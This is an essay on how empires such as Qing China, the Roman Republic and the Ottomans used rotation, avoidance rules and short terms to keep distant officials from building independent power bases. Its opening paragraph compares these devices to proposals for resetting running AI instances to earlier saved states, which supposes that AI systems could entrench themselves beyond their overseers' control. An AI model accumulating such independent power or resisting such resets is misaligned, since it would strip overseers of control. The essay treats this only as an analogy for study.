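# Rotation, avoidance rules and short terms for officials, compared with resetting AI instances

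## What are rotation, avoidance rules and short terms meant to prevent?

Before the railway and the telegraph, rulers of large empires relied on officials they seldom saw, posted weeks or months of travel away, to collect taxes, hear lawsuits and command soldiers. Rulers feared that these officials would build independent power in the regions they governed, and very different empires used the same three devices to prevent it. Rotation moves officials from post to post, or in and out of office, on a schedule or at the ruler's will. An avoidance rule bars an official from posts where he has ties, such as his native region or an office that a relative holds. A short term limits an official's tenure to a brief period set in advance, often one to three years. China's emperors relied on avoidance rules and frequent moves, the Roman Republic on one-year commands, and the Ottoman sultans on moving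 governors, judges and military landholders between posts. For closely related reasons, some researchers now propose periodically returning running copies of AI models to an earlier saved state.

### Why a ruler must trust people he cannot watch

Rulers send governors because distant places are hard to run from the capital. In *Roman History, 52.22*, Cassius Dio gives Maecenas, an adviser to the future emperor Augustus, a speech arguing that even Italy is too large for magistrates in the capital to run well, because "a governor ought always to be present in the district he governs". A governor needs money in hand to pay a garrison and troops who obey him at once to stop a raid. He could use the same money and troops to ignore the capital, but the ruler cannot withhold them without defeating the purpose of sending him.

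An episode from the reign of the Roman emperor Caligula illustrates the problem. Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History*, 59.20.7, that when Lucius Piso was chosen by lot to govern Africa, Caligula worried that Piso's pride might lead him to rebel, especially since the post came with many troops, both citizen and foreign. Dio mentions no disloyal act by Piso.

Barkey (1996), in *In Different Times*, describes the same problem in the Ottoman Empire between 1550 and 1650. The sultans needed regional elites to control society, but those elites might end up with more power than the central state. Barkey treats this as common to "patrimonial" empires, a term from the German sociologist Max Weber. Adams explains in *Rule of the Father*, an essay on early modern European politics, that Weber used it mainly for governments that rulers built on their own family households. Officials in such a state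 are something like the ruler's servants. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry on *patrimonialism*, the ruler fills his administration with slaves, mercenaries, conscripts or other groups with no independent power base, and keeps out the old landed aristocracy. A separate reference article, *Patrimonialism*, adds celibates and eunuchs, who would have no legitimate sons to found a line to rival the ruler's.

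Weber's analysis of patrimonial rulers also covered rotation, which, as Barkey notes, he found in both Frankish courts and Islamic empires. Rotation complements the appointment of slaves and eunuchs. Such appointees start out dependent on the ruler, and rotation limits what they may acquire afterwards, which could be a good deal if a slave governed a rich province for twenty years. The Ottoman ruling class was formally enslaved to the sultan, but Barkey calls bondage only one of several devices of control.

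### How an official builds a power base

An official's power base is the local allies, followers, revenue and troops that he can use without the consent of the centre, meaning the ruler or government that appoints and moves him. He becomes entrenched when this base gives him so much independent support that the centre can no longer easily remove or direct him.

He may bring some of that support with him. A man who goes to govern the region where he grew up already has cousins, land and old friends there, along with his family's debts and quarrels. People there will help him for reasons unrelated to his appointment, and they will keep helping him if the central government revokes it.

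A governor who arrives as a stranger needs time to build connections. He has to learn who owns which fields and who can raise a hundred labourers by the end of the week. The people who can tell him are the local notables, the region's rich and influential families. He decides a lawsuit in one family's favour and overlooks another's unpaid taxes. They lend him money or propose a marriage. Barkey writes of patron-client ties, in which a powerful man exchanges protection and favours for support, and of local networks that might have become bases of opposition. Nobody involved need be thinking of rebellion. Much of this is ordinary administration, so the central government has trouble telling a governor who is doing his job from one who is building his own local power.

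The ties become harder to undo when a governor appoints his own subordinates. If the central government appoints the captains, tax collectors and secretaries who serve under him, they have careers to make elsewhere and some reason to report on him. When he appoints them himself, their prospects depend on his, and the capital learns about the province largely from his own followers.

Money and soldiers come last, because they turn an official's influence into the ability to refuse orders. An official who keeps back part of the taxes can pay men himself, and the men he pays have a reason to follow him. A letter of dismissal then has little force, and the centre has to bargain or send an army. In Cassius Dio's *Roman History* (52.23), Maecenas recommends fixed salaries for governors, graded by the importance of the post. He argues that governors cannot live abroad on their own resources and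 should not go on spending without limit.

The sequence is less strict than described here. Piso would have commanded his soldiers from his first day in Africa. But soldiers who obey a governor's routine orders may not follow him against the emperor, and whether they do depends a great deal on the ties he has had time to form with their officers and paymasters.

### What each device interrupts

An avoidance rule bars an official from governing a place where he already has kin or property. To apply it, the central government only needs to know where he comes from and who his relatives are. The rule has no effect after he arrives, so it does not stop him from forming local ties if he stays for two decades.

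Short terms limit the time an official has to make new ties, on the assumption that trust, marriages and a loyal staff take longer to build than the term lasts. They also discourage other people from forming ties with the official. A notable who knows that the governor will leave next spring has less reason to lend him money or stake a family's safety on him. Barkey applies the sociologist Robert Merton's concept of "socially expected durations", shared expectations about how long someone will hold a position or how long a relationship will last. Merton distinguished these expectations from actual durations and thought that the expectations themselves shape what people do.

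Rotation cuts an official's existing local ties by moving him elsewhere. In the Ottoman Empire, Barkey writes, "a rotating land holder or judge gathered no clients", and landholders rarely developed much social or political hold over the peasants on their land. Barkey adds that because local ties were always in disorder, both officials and the populace looked for favours to the capital, which handed out the next post. The sultans also moved different kinds of officials at different intervals, so a judge and a military landholder in the same district seldom had long to get used to each other. This made it harder for officials to form alliances with one another as well as with locals.

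Dio's Maecenas would have found rotation alone inadequate. He wants governors to serve at least three years, barring misconduct, and at most five. He says a single year teaches a man only his basic duties and dismisses him before he can use what he has learned, while many years in office make men conceited and encourage them to rebel. He adds that the more important posts should never go to the same man consecutively, because governing several provinces in succession is no different from governing one if he holds office for longer than is advisable. He wants men to go home between posts and live as ordinary citizens for a while, which he thinks improves them.

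Barkey and Dio disagree about where the danger lies. Barkey places it in an official's network, so a man whom the sultan removes from his network loses most of what made him a threat. Dio places it at least partly in the man himself, because long command changes him wherever he serves. The two views are compatible, but only Dio's covers a general who has passed through four rich provinces in twelve years, and who may have no roots in any of them but still have a fortune, a reputation and friends at court. Dio offers no cases in support, and he qualifies the claim about rebellion with "in many cases". He did know the work, since World History Encyclopedia's *Cassius Dio* lists Africa, Dalmatia and Upper Pannonia, on the Danube frontier, among his own commands. He wrote the speech more than two centuries after its supposed date, so it is better evidence of what an experienced third-century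 governor thought than of any advice Augustus received.

### What the devices leave in the office, and the alternatives

Rotation, avoidance rules and short terms leave a post's revenue and soldiers in place, so the successor takes over the same treasury and legions. If he is ambitious and the army is large, he may be as dangerous in his first month as his predecessor was in his tenth year. Rulers who worried about this had other methods, and most used several at once.

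Rulers took hostages, usually by keeping officials' sons or wives at court, so that officials who rebelled would lose their families. They sent inspectors to report on officials through a channel the officials did not control. Nizam al-Mulk, chief minister of the Seljuk sultans, wrote in his late eleventh-century manual *Book of Government; or, Rules for Kings* that a king has a duty to inquire into the condition of his peasantry and army, both far and near. Rulers also split civil from military command, so that whoever held the money did not lead the troops, and made provinces smaller, so that each governor had fewer resources for a rebellion.

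Caligula combined the last two in Piso's case. He divided the province and gave the army, together with the Numidians nearby, to another official, and Dio says that the arrangement still held in his own day. Under Maecenas's more elaborate plan, a former consul has general charge of each district and hears appeals. Two former praetors (magistrates a rank below the consuls) serve with him. One handles private persons and supplies, and the other handles the public business of the cities and commands the soldiers. Where two legions winter in one province, each of the two praetors commands one, and Maecenas advises against trusting any single commander with more than two. Only the emperor may punish prominent private citizens or centurions drawn from the levies, because people who feared a governor enough might act against the emperor as well as the governor.

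Cassius Dio's *Roman History* reports that Augustus returned the weaker provinces to the senate and kept the stronger ones, alleging that they had enemies on their borders or could begin a serious revolt on their own (*53.12.2*). The emperor appointed lieutenants himself to govern provinces with more than one legion (*53.15*). Methods like these change the powers of the office, and they weaken defence in war because a governor cannot give orders to the troops in the next province.

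### The rule on paper and the time in office

A rule about tenure shows what a government wanted, but actual tenures often differed from it. Cassius Dio reports in *Roman History, 53.14*, that in provinces where Roman governors nominally drew lots for a year's command, the emperors came to control the draw by admitting exactly as many candidates as there were provinces. Some emperors sent men they had chosen themselves and let certain of them stay for more than a year. In the Ottoman Empire, Barkey writes, the sultans made a concerted attempt to rotate all provincial offices, while individuals made special arrangements that turned temporary posts into hereditary ones, and the state carried out both policies at once. Barkey believes that this mixture still strengthened the central government, but warns that no reliable empire-wide statistics exist on how many posts rotated and how many passed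 from father to son.

Exceptions do disproportionate damage because officials who win extensions often have wealth, friends at court or an army in the middle of a war, so the rule tends to be waived for the very men it was supposed to restrain.

A fixed term lets the centre replace an official without accusing him of anything. The province expects the change, his successor may already be on the road, and refusing to go would amount to declaring a revolt. However, the official can plan around the date and take what he can before it arrives. If the ruler can remove him at any time, he stays attentive to the court because he never knows how long he has. But every dismissal then signals displeasure, and an official who sees it coming may decide to fight. Removal at will also requires a ruler who notices the danger early and is still strong enough to act, while a schedule can work even under a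 lazy one.

Rulers could move officials often for reasons other than fear of entrenchment. Barkey gives two for the Ottoman pattern. There were more candidates than positions, so moving people in and out gave each of them some employment, and when the treasury was empty, temporary appointments spared the state from paying all its officials all the time. In Barkey's account, officials mixed old practices with new necessities and repeated what turned out to benefit the state, so the system was not a wholly rational design. It seems safer to read most such systems this way than to assume that somebody invented them for a single purpose. The strongest statements of purpose come from writers like Dio, who had an argument to make.

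### Whom the devices protect, and who stays

Rotation, avoidance rules and short terms were designed to protect the central government from its own officials, not to protect subjects from the central government. They can succeed at this while leaving subjects less protected. Barkey describes the Ottoman system as destabilising locally while stabilising the centre. Rotation impoverished the judges, who might otherwise have become allies of the peasants, and they came to exploit the peasants instead. Subjects could even have reason to want an entrenched governor, if he was the only person who could refuse an unreasonable demand from the capital.

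No one rotates the ruler, either. Augustus did promise to govern his share of the provinces for only ten years, but he renewed the term each time it ran out. Cassius Dio (*Roman History* 53.13) thought Augustus set the limit to keep the Romans from thinking he had a monarchy in mind.

Some people stay in a district while its officials come and go. The peasants in Barkey's account saw many officials in one lifetime, regarded them all as outsiders and tried to avoid them. Local notables and permanent office staff, such as the clerks who kept their places in a Chinese magistrate's office while its head changed, had more to gain from the turnover. A new official who does not know the district needs them to explain the tax registers, the boundaries and the old lawsuits. The more often the centre replaces officials, the more those officials depend on them.

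## How did China keep officials out of their home regions and on the move?

Chinese governments barred officials from governing their home regions for about two thousand years, with gaps and exceptions. The rule covered the centrally appointed heads of provinces, prefectures and counties, and in later centuries their deputies too.

### From the Han dynasty to the Ming

Under the Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE), emperors came to appoint outsiders as governors of commanderies, regions made up of several counties, while the governors hired their own staff locally. By the second century CE the court was worried about officials doing each other favours. If a man from one province inspected a second, and a man from the second inspected the first, each could overlook offences by the other's friends and relatives. The *History of the Later Han*, a fifth-century dynastic history, reports that the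 court first banned this kind of mutual supervision between families joined by marriage and between men from two provinces. It later added a stricter rule, the "three mutualities". The full wording has not survived, and historians cannot be sure what all three were.

The rule affected an official called Shi Bi when the court named him governor of Shanyang. His wife came from a county there, so he reported the tie, and the court sent him to Pingyuan instead. Shi Bi was not a native of Shanyang, so a ban covering only officials' home regions would have allowed the appointment.

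In the 170s the court scholar Cai Yong attacked the three mutualities in a memorial to the emperor. He wrote that You and Ji, two northern provinces that had supplied the empire with armour and horses, had suffered years of war and hunger. Senior posts there stood empty while ministers in the capital spent months choosing candidates, and people told him this was because the ministers were trying not to break the three mutualities. You bordered the steppe, so the delay was dangerous. Cai Yong thought that an official who feared the law would behave properly wherever he came from. He cited men of the earlier Han who had governed their own home regions, such as Zhu Maichen, and asked the emperor to choose provincial inspectors by ability. The emperor did not do so. The *History of the Later Han* also blames the rule for the long vacancies, but its compiler may have followed the memorial, so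 the claim probably rests on Cai Yong alone.

The empire broke up soon afterwards, for reasons that an avoidance rule could not address. In 188, with rebels active in several regions, the court began sending senior ministers to govern provinces, with authority over both troops and civil administration. One of them, Liu Yan, took over Yi province, in modern Sichuan. Although he was an outsider there, he stopped obeying the capital, and when he died in 194 the province passed to his son.

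Powerful local families held much of the staff positions in local government during the centuries of division that followed. The Sui dynasty, which reunified China in 589, took the power to appoint subordinates away from local governors and gave it to the Ministry of Personnel in the capital. Du You, a Tang official who finished a history of institutions in 801, wrote that Han counties had mostly drawn their deputies from the same commandery, while the Sui used outsiders throughout. In 594 the Sui also ordered deputies in prefectures and counties to leave after three years and not to serve again. The Tang (618 to 907) kept the principle, and an edict of 765 barred men from office in their home prefecture and county and in the counties next to it, except in the two capital regions.

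The first Ming emperor, who reigned from 1368 to 1398, had the strictest rule, sending southerners to posts in the north and northerners to posts in the south. His successors relaxed it, barring officials only from serving in their own provinces and exempting education officials. On paper, a full Ming term lasted nine years, with a review every three.

### The Qing rules

The Manchus ruled China as the Qing dynasty from 1644 to 1911 and kept the Ming ban on officials serving in their home provinces. According to a Columbia University teaching website, an official also could not serve in a neighbouring province, and he usually moved to a new post after three years. Instead of a ban on neighbouring provinces, histories of the period often describe a distance limit, under which, from 1703, a man could not take a post within 500 *li* (roughly 290 kilometres) of his home, even across a provincial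 border. Under that rule, a man whose home was near the edge of a large province could still serve at the far end of the neighbouring one.

The rules also covered relatives. If an appointment would have placed one close relative under another in the same chain of command, the junior man normally had to ask for a transfer. Education officials only had to avoid their home prefecture. The ban on serving in one's home province meant little to bannermen, members of the hereditary military households that had served the Manchus during the conquest, because the state registered them by military unit and not by province. The magistrate who ran the county of Qufu, Confucius's home town, took office through a special procedure that involved the Confucius family.

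According to Columbia University, the avoidance rule was meant to stop officials from favouring their home communities, a milder purpose than preventing rebellion. Officials wrote to the emperor that they served the state while in office, but wanted policies that favoured their own community when they were at home. A magistrate who forgave his cousins' taxes posed no military threat, but the court still had reason to post him elsewhere.

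The court did worry about the loyalty of its top provincial officials. Chu and Saywell (1984), in *Career Patterns in the Ch'ing Dynasty*, studied governors-general, who held the highest post outside the capital and usually oversaw two provinces. In the dynasty's first years, 77.6% of new appointments went to Chinese bannermen, who spoke Chinese and whom the Manchus trusted more than other Chinese. Until the dynasty's final century, the court seldom appointed Han Chinese, the majority population, as governors-general in the distant west and south-west. A man's ethnic group seems to have mattered at least as much as his home region for these posts.

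The court also made powerful officials watch each other. It gave governors-general and provincial governors overlapping duties and, in Chu and Saywell's view, left the boundary vague on purpose. In 1711 there was a bribery scandal over the provincial examinations in the lower Yangzi region. The governor, Zhang Boxing, accused the governor-general, Gali, of extorting half a million ounces of silver from the chief examiner. Gali sent in seven charges against Zhang, which reached the court first. The Kangxi emperor suspended both men and had two of his bondservants, who ran the imperial textile works nearby, report to him in secret. He eventually dismissed Gali and let Zhang keep his post. A governor-general could hardly build a private following without a rival of nearly equal rank noticing.

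### How long officials stayed

The three-year term was more a convention than a limit. The government reviewed officials every three years, and three years' service helped qualify a magistrate for transfer to a more important county. Most magistrates served less than three years.

Chu and Saywell compiled their list of 504 governors-general from the dynasty's official history and checked it against other registers. They included the men who ran grain transport and river works, and left out those who only acted in the post or never took it up. Full biographical details exist for fewer than a quarter of the 504, and the records are thinnest for the early decades. Governors-general held each post for an average of two years and nine months. Because 201 of the 504 held the office more than once, the average man spent five years and two months as a governor-general in all. Only 8.9% returned to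 a post they had held before.

Under the Qianlong emperor (1736 to 1796), a governor-general's total service rose to an average of seven years and two months, while the average stay of a Han Chinese in any one post fell from four years and eleven months to three years. These figures fit a court that trusted its senior men but did not want them to settle. Only 15% of governors-general were promoted directly from the governorship of the same area, mostly in frontier provinces, where long journeys and the need for local experience made such promotions practical. Chu and Saywell call the court's fear of regional power bases "far from proved" by such numbers, though they think a court without that fear would have made more of these promotions.

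They are less careful about ethnicity. They conclude that the court transferred Han Chinese much more often than others, because Han Chinese made up 44% of governors-general but held the provincial posts for only 34% of the time. But their own averages per post are almost identical, at about two years and eight months for Han Chinese and two years and seven months for Manchus. The 44% counts men and the 34% counts years, and the two differ mainly because the court gave Han Chinese fewer second and third posts.

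Further down the hierarchy, officials moved even faster. For the lower posts Chu and Saywell reproduce counts by other historians, Wei Hsiu-mei for the two provincial commissioners and Li Kuo-ch'i and colleagues for prefects and magistrates:

| Post | Period | Tenures under three years | Tenures under one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial financial commissioner | 1796–1908 | 81.6% | 45.9% |
| Provincial judge | 1796–1908 | 89.6% | 40.1% |
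| Prefect | 1644–1911 | 76.1% | 46.7% |
| Magistrate of an independent department | 1644–1911 | 80.5% | 51.3% |
| District (county) magistrate | 1644–1911 | 78.8% | 49.0% |

About half of all county magistrates left within roughly a year. That figure depends partly on whether the count includes temporary stand-ins, who would add many short stays. Chu and Saywell excluded them from their list of governors-general. Even allowing for this, so many magistrates left in under three years that only a small minority completed the conventional term.

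Deliberate rotation accounts for only part of this turnover. More than a third of the magistrates who left within a year went to higher posts. Others fell ill, died, or went home to mourn a parent, as the law required. Whatever the reason, local families could expect a new magistrate to leave soon. About a quarter of tenures as governor-general ended in demotion or dismissal. In Zhili, the province around the capital, the share was 53.5%, perhaps because the court could see officials' mistakes more easily there. Floods, bandits and military defeats accounted for close to 85% of dismissals for incompetence, and a superior could lose his post over a subordinate's misconduct.

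Xi (2018), in *All the Emperor's Men?*, studied the same question for provincial governors by comparing changes in office with outbreaks of armed conflict in each province. Conflict raised a Han governor's chance of punishment, but for Manchu governors the link was mostly too weak to detect. Newly appointed Han governors reduced conflict more than new Manchu governors did, while Han governors already in post made no measurable difference. This may mean that governors do their most useful work early, which would favour short terms. But the court sent Han governors to provinces that were already in trouble, and some trouble subsides anyway, so the result only weakly supports moving officials often.

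### Easy counties for beginners, hard ones for veterans

At the start of the eighteenth century the Ministry of Personnel filled most county posts by drawing lots. The lottery made it difficult to arrange a favourable posting, but it could put a complete beginner in charge of a lock on the Grand Canal, which carried grain to the capital. In 1728 a provincial official called Jin Hong proposed to the Yongzheng emperor that the government label difficult counties, and the ministry put the system into effect in 1732. The four labels marked busy highways, heavy official business, tax arrears, and a violent or thieving population. In counties with three or four labels the provincial governor chose the magistrate, subject to approval from the capital. The ministry was supposed to choose the magistrates for the remaining, routine counties.

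To find out what difference the labels made, Koss, in *Political Geography of Empire*, traced the careers of the 107 county magistrates serving in 1800 in Shandong, a north-eastern coastal province. He took their names from the provincial gazetteer, an official local history, and their earlier posts from personnel files. First-time officials made up 20% of magistrates in counties with four labels, 32% in those with three and well over 60% in routine counties. The routine county of Juye received Ma Qipeng, a forty-year-old with no degree who had bought his eligibility for office and paid extra for a quicker appointment. Koss expects similar patterns in other provinces, but his career evidence covers only Shandong in 1800.

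Local governments also differed in size. By the end of the dynasty, 60% of counties with four labels had an assistant magistrate, compared with 5% of routine ones. These assistants were outsiders too, but they moved between counties less often than their superiors, so they could tell a new magistrate about local politics. An inexperienced magistrate in a routine county, who moved as often as the rules intended, usually had no such assistant and knew the least about local politics when he arrived.

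Koss also shows how far the capital had given up choosing county magistrates. In 1750 the ministry's lottery placed only about ten men a month, at most a third of all appointments. By 1800 its share was 22%, and by 1850 it was 18%. The capital assigned most other appointees to a province, where the governor gave them odd jobs until he found them a county. An older view held that the lottery placed 23 men a month and filled 944 of the county posts, but that would have worked only if magistrates stayed about three and a half years, and they left sooner.

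Magistrates therefore moved from county to county but stayed under the provincial governor's control. Wang Daoheng, who took over the routine county of Gaoyuan in 1800 at seventy, had served in Shandong for 43 years and in about a dozen of its counties. He must have had few roots in any of them, but he knew the province better than any governor who came to run it. Wang seems to have been honest and hardworking, but a dishonest governor could use his control over postings to build a private network.

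Guo Tai came close to building such a network in Shandong, where he was a senior official in the 1770s and later governor. He had counties relabelled as difficult so that the right to fill their posts would pass to the province. Pu County went from no labels to three. Chen Juecheng, a magistrate, paid for his promotion there with a jade ornament that cost 1,000 taels (ounces) of silver, and then with another 1,000 taels in cash. The ministry eventually refused to let Guo Tai upgrade a county unless he downgraded another, and in 1782 the court condemned him to death. The court could still break up a network like this once it investigated. But many of Guo Tai's labels outlived him, and Shandong kept a cluster of wealthy, supposedly difficult counties in its north-west until the dynasty fell.

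The ministry did sometimes use its veto. When the post of magistrate in Yutai County fell vacant in 1800, it rejected the governor's first candidate as too inexperienced. Shandong's officials replied that no magistrate in the province met all the requirements, and obtained the post for an assistant magistrate with more than five years' service. Rules on tenure, discipline and health left so few eligible candidates that governors routinely asked for exceptions, and the ministry spent much of its time deciding which to grant.

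### Tang frontier generals before the revolt of 755

The generals who commanded the Tang frontier were far better placed than these civil officials to start a war, and one of them, An Lushan, nearly destroyed the dynasty. Sima Guang, who completed a chronicle of Chinese history in 1084, blamed the end of rotation. He wrote that early Tang emperors had not left frontier commanders in post for long, let them hold commands in absentia or given one man several commands at once. All three customs lapsed under the emperor Xuanzong (reigned 712 to 756), and some generals stayed for more than ten years. The chief minister, Li Linfu, then urged the emperor to appoint generals of non-Chinese origin, who were unlikely to rise to the ministry and challenge Li.

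An Lushan fits this account closely. He took over the Pinglu command in the north-east in 742, added neighbouring Fanyang in 744 and Hedong in 751, and kept all three until he rebelled in December 755. His home was Yingzhou, the frontier town where Pinglu had its headquarters. Early in 755 he asked to replace 32 Chinese officers with non-Chinese ones, and the emperor agreed. By then he had his own captains, had long known the soldiers and controlled much of their supply.

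The army had changed along with the length of governors' terms. The Tang had once manned its frontiers largely with militiamen who served in turn and went home. By the 740s it relied on professional soldiers who stayed on the frontier for years, often with their families. Official figures for 742 put about 490,000 men in the frontier commands, including some 184,000 in the three that An Lushan came to hold. Meanwhile, the armies around the capital had decayed. Even a governor who had been in Fanyang for only three years would have had more good troops than the emperor could quickly assemble against him.

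Wang Zhongsi's case suggests that a commander's time with his troops mattered as well as their number. In 746 he held four frontier commands, one more than An Lushan ever did, but he had held all four together for only about a year when the court recalled him in 747 on a charge of plotting in favour of the crown prince. He obeyed, narrowly escaped execution and ended his career in a minor post. But the two men also differed in other ways. Wang had grown up in the palace, while An Lushan had a powerful enemy at court, the minister Yang Guozhong, who kept warning the emperor that An would revolt. An had good reason to think that a summons to the capital in 755 was a trap. A commander on a three-year rotation might have feared the summons less, because leaving would have been normal.

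The war led to the longer loss of control. To end the fighting in 763, the court let several surrendered rebel generals govern the territory they held in Hebei, in the north-east. They kept the taxes they collected, and for most of the remaining century and a half of Tang rule their armies or families chose their successors. Long tenure had probably helped make the revolt possible, but in Hebei after the war it was a result of the court's weakness. The court lost the region because it lacked the means to finish the war.

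### Zeng Guofan and late Qing regionalism

In the 1850s the Qing court suspended its avoidance rule. The Taiping rebels had risen in the far southern province of Guangxi in 1851 and pushed north into Hunan in 1852, and the regular armies failed to stop them. Zeng Guofan, a senior official in the capital, had gone home to Hunan in 1852 to mourn his mother. In January 1853 the court ordered him to help organise the province's militia, and he used the assignment to build a new army.

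Zeng built his army on the ties the avoidance rule was supposed to break. He picked commanders he knew, mostly Hunanese scholars, and they picked their own officers, who recruited soldiers from their home districts. When a commander died or left, his unit usually broke up. Regular troops of the time served under officers they barely knew and often ran away, whereas Zeng's men served beside neighbours, and their families would hear how they behaved.

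The court remained wary of the risk. In 1854, after Zeng recaptured Wuchang, a major city on the Yangzi, the emperor named him acting governor of Hubei but withdrew the appointment within days. According to a story that circulated later, a minister had warned that a private person who could summon ten thousand men from his own village was no blessing to the state. In 1857 Zeng asked for a governor's powers so that he could raise money without begging other officials for it, and the court left him at home for over a year. It gave him territory to govern only in 1860, after the imperial forces around Nanjing had collapsed. He received the three provinces of the lower Yangzi, which did not include Hunan, his home province, where the court had let him recruit but never let him govern.

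Historians disagree about what this arrangement did to the dynasty. In the 1930s, Luo Ergang argued that armies had come to belong to their generals, and Franz Michael and Stanley Spector later described the growth of regional powers that Beijing could no longer direct. The main evidence is military and financial. Provinces paid for the new armies largely with the *lijin*, a tax on goods in transit introduced in 1853, and Beijing never had a full account of what they collected. Xi also writes that provincial governors did not control troops directly before the rebellion, and that afterwards they gained military powers and the provinces had more fiscal autonomy. On several critical occasions, Han officials delayed carrying out imperial orders and put regional interests first. In 1900, when the court declared war on the foreign powers during the Boxer rising, the leading southern governors-general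 made their own arrangements with foreign consuls and stayed out of the war.

Kwang-Ching Liu answered in the 1970s that this regional power had strict limits, because the court still decided who held every senior post. Zeng disbanded most of his army soon after he took Nanjing in 1864, and he accepted a transfer to Zhili four years later. Chu and Saywell's figures support Liu on this point. Governors-general spent the least total time in office between roughly the 1840s and the 1870s, the years of war, and the share of tenures ending in dismissal last peaked in the 1880s. Senior provincial officials sometimes spent customs revenue without permission, but Chu and Saywell judge that this was too rare to threaten the central government's financial authority.

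The career of Li Hongzhang, Zeng's protégé, offers evidence for both sides. He raised a second regional army in his native Anhui, then governed Zhili from 1870 to 1895, an unusually long tenure by Qing standards, and built arsenals and a navy there. When Japan defeated his forces in 1895, the court removed him from Zhili, and he complied. He had drawn his soldiers from his home region, but he was an outsider in Zhili. He was so hard to replace there because he had found the money and foreign weapons for a modern army when the capital had not.

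Home ties therefore seem the weaker explanation for whatever control the court lost. They explain how Zeng raised reliable troops so quickly, but outsiders as well as natives collected the *lijin*, and the tax continued after his soldiers had gone home. Liu is right that the court could still move its governors, but moving them mattered less once each successor took over a provincial treasury and army that Beijing had not funded.

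Yuan Shikai, who came from Henan, trained the dynasty's best modern troops from the 1890s and became governor-general of Zhili after Li. In 1907 the court moved him to a post in the capital, and in January 1909 it dismissed him. He went home without resisting. When revolution broke out in October 1911, the court found that the officers he had trained would not fight hard for anyone else. It recalled him and made him prime minister, and in February 1912 he arranged the emperor's abdication.

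## Why did Rome give governors one year, and what happened when they stayed longer?

The Roman Republic controlled its governors mainly by limiting their terms. Voters chose new magistrates every year, and a man's right to command ran out after a year unless the senate or the people extended it. Rome had no ministry to move officials from post to post and no rule against governing one's native region. It hardly needed such a rule, since its governors came from the aristocracy of a single city.

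### One year in office and a province by lot

According to tradition, the Romans drove out their last king in 509 BC and replaced him with two consuls. The consuls kept most of the king's powers, including command of the army, but each could block the other and both left office after a year. Livy, who wrote his history of Rome under Augustus, attributed Roman freedom more to the time limit than to any reduction in the powers. The story is partly legend, so his account is better evidence of what educated Romans of his own day believed than of anyone's reasons in 509.

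The one-year limit also suited aristocrats for reasons unrelated to kings. Their families competed for the consulship and the military victories that often came with it, and when one man kept a command for a second year, another man of his rank missed a turn. Later laws spread the honours further. A law of 180 BC set minimum ages for the higher offices, which by the first century BC were 40 for a praetor and 43 for a consul, according to *Roman Government in the Provinces*, a guide to the laws from California State University, Northridge (CSUN). These limits did little to stop a tyrant, but they kept talented young men from overtaking their elders. In 81 BC the dictator Sulla added a rule that a consul had to wait ten years before holding the office again.

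Praetors judged lawsuits in Rome and governed the permanent provinces abroad, and they drew lots each year for these posts. The lottery kept a man's friends from giving him a rich province, and a loser could blame his luck instead of his colleagues. Because a future governor did not know which province he would get, he also had little time to arrange allies there. But colleagues could trade what they drew. Cicero, consul in 63 BC, gave up Macedonia to his fellow consul, whose support he needed against the conspirator Catiline. The tribune Gaius Gracchus carried a law in 123 or 122 BC that made the senate name the consuls' provinces before the election, when it could not yet know whom it was rewarding.

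A governor had very few people to restrain him inside his province. Devereaux writes in *Collections*, his series of essays on ancient history, that governing a province was about as close as a Roman aristocrat could come to being a king. A governor had perhaps fifty people around him, including official staff, slaves and friends, and left daily administration to the towns. If he had no war to fight, he travelled a customary circuit, stopping in each major town for a few days or at most a week or two, and tried to finish as his year ended. Most towns would have seen him only once, so local families had little opportunity to attach themselves to him.

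### More provinces than magistrates

A year was long enough while Rome fought its neighbours in central Italy and the soldiers went home after the summer. In 327 BC the consul Quintus Publilius Philo was still besieging Palaepolis, a Greek town near Naples, when his year ran out. The people voted that he should carry on "in place of a consul" until the war there ended. This is the first known case of prorogation, the extension of a magistrate's command beyond its year.

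At first prorogation probably strengthened the senate's hold over its generals, because a commander who wanted another year had to please the senate. A review of Brennan's *The Praetorship in the Roman Republic* (2001) quotes the Greek historian Polybius, who wrote in the second century BC that the senate decided whether commanders could finish what they had begun, since it could replace them or keep them on at the end of the year. The uncertainty could also distort a general's judgement. In the winter of 198 to 197 BC, Titus Quinctius Flamininus negotiated with King Philip V of Macedon without knowing whether he would keep his command. Livy writes that Flamininus wanted to be free to push for war if he stayed and for peace if he had to leave. The senate kept him on, and he defeated Philip the following summer.

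Extending governors' terms became routine because Rome had too few praetors. It took over Macedonia and Africa as provinces in the 140s BC but went on electing only six praetors a year. Two of them had to judge cases in the city, which left four for six overseas provinces. The review follows the historian Ernst Badian, who saw that from 146 BC the senate had to extend some governors' terms every year to fill the posts. New praetors first drew lots for the city courts, and those left over drew lots for the provinces together with men held over from the year before. Gaius Marius, later Rome's leading general, served as a praetor in the city in 115 BC and drew Further Spain for 114, so one election gave him two posts. The people could have elected more praetors, but the senate declined to add any, probably because each new praetor would have been another rival for the two consulships.

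As commanders stayed away longer, the Romans began to limit where they could go. Drogula (2011) argues in *The Lex Porcia and the Development of Legal Restraints on Roman Governors* that earlier generals had almost complete freedom because Romans cared about results. In 207 BC the consul Gaius Claudius Nero secretly left his own war in southern Italy to help his colleague destroy a Carthaginian army in the north, and nobody considered this a crime. A law of about 100 BC barred governors from leading troops out of their provinces without a decree of the senate, except in transit or for reasons of state. Drogula thinks the exception for reasons of state was risky to use, because a governor on trial might have had to prove that his reasons were good.

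Sulla tried to restore the annual term by matching the number of governors to the number of provinces. He raised the number of praetors to eight and, according to CSUN's guide, had praetors and consuls spend a year in Rome and then a year in a province, which produced ten governors a year for about ten provinces. Balsdon (1939), in *Consular Provinces under the Late Republic*, denies that Sulla separated the two years so strictly, and lists consuls who left for their provinces before their year in Rome was over. The balance did not last, since by Devereaux's count Rome had fourteen provinces when the Republic collapsed, largely because of Pompey's conquests in the East. Unplanned events could also extend a governor's term, as when Verres stayed in Sicily for three years because his intended successor was busy with the slave revolt of Spartacus.

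### How a general won over his army

In the 60s BC the people's assemblies also began to vote commands lasting several years. In 67 BC they gave Pompey three years to clear the Mediterranean of pirates, and in 66 they added the war against King Mithridates of Pontus, on the Black Sea. In 59 they gave Julius Caesar Cisalpine Gaul, in northern Italy, and Illyricum, across the Adriatic, for five years, and the senate added Gaul beyond the Alps. In 55 the tribune Gaius Trebonius proposed five-year commands in Syria and the two Spains for the consuls, Crassus and Pompey. According to Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 39.33), his measure let them use as many soldiers as they wished and make war or peace with whomever they pleased. Another law extended Caesar's command the same year.

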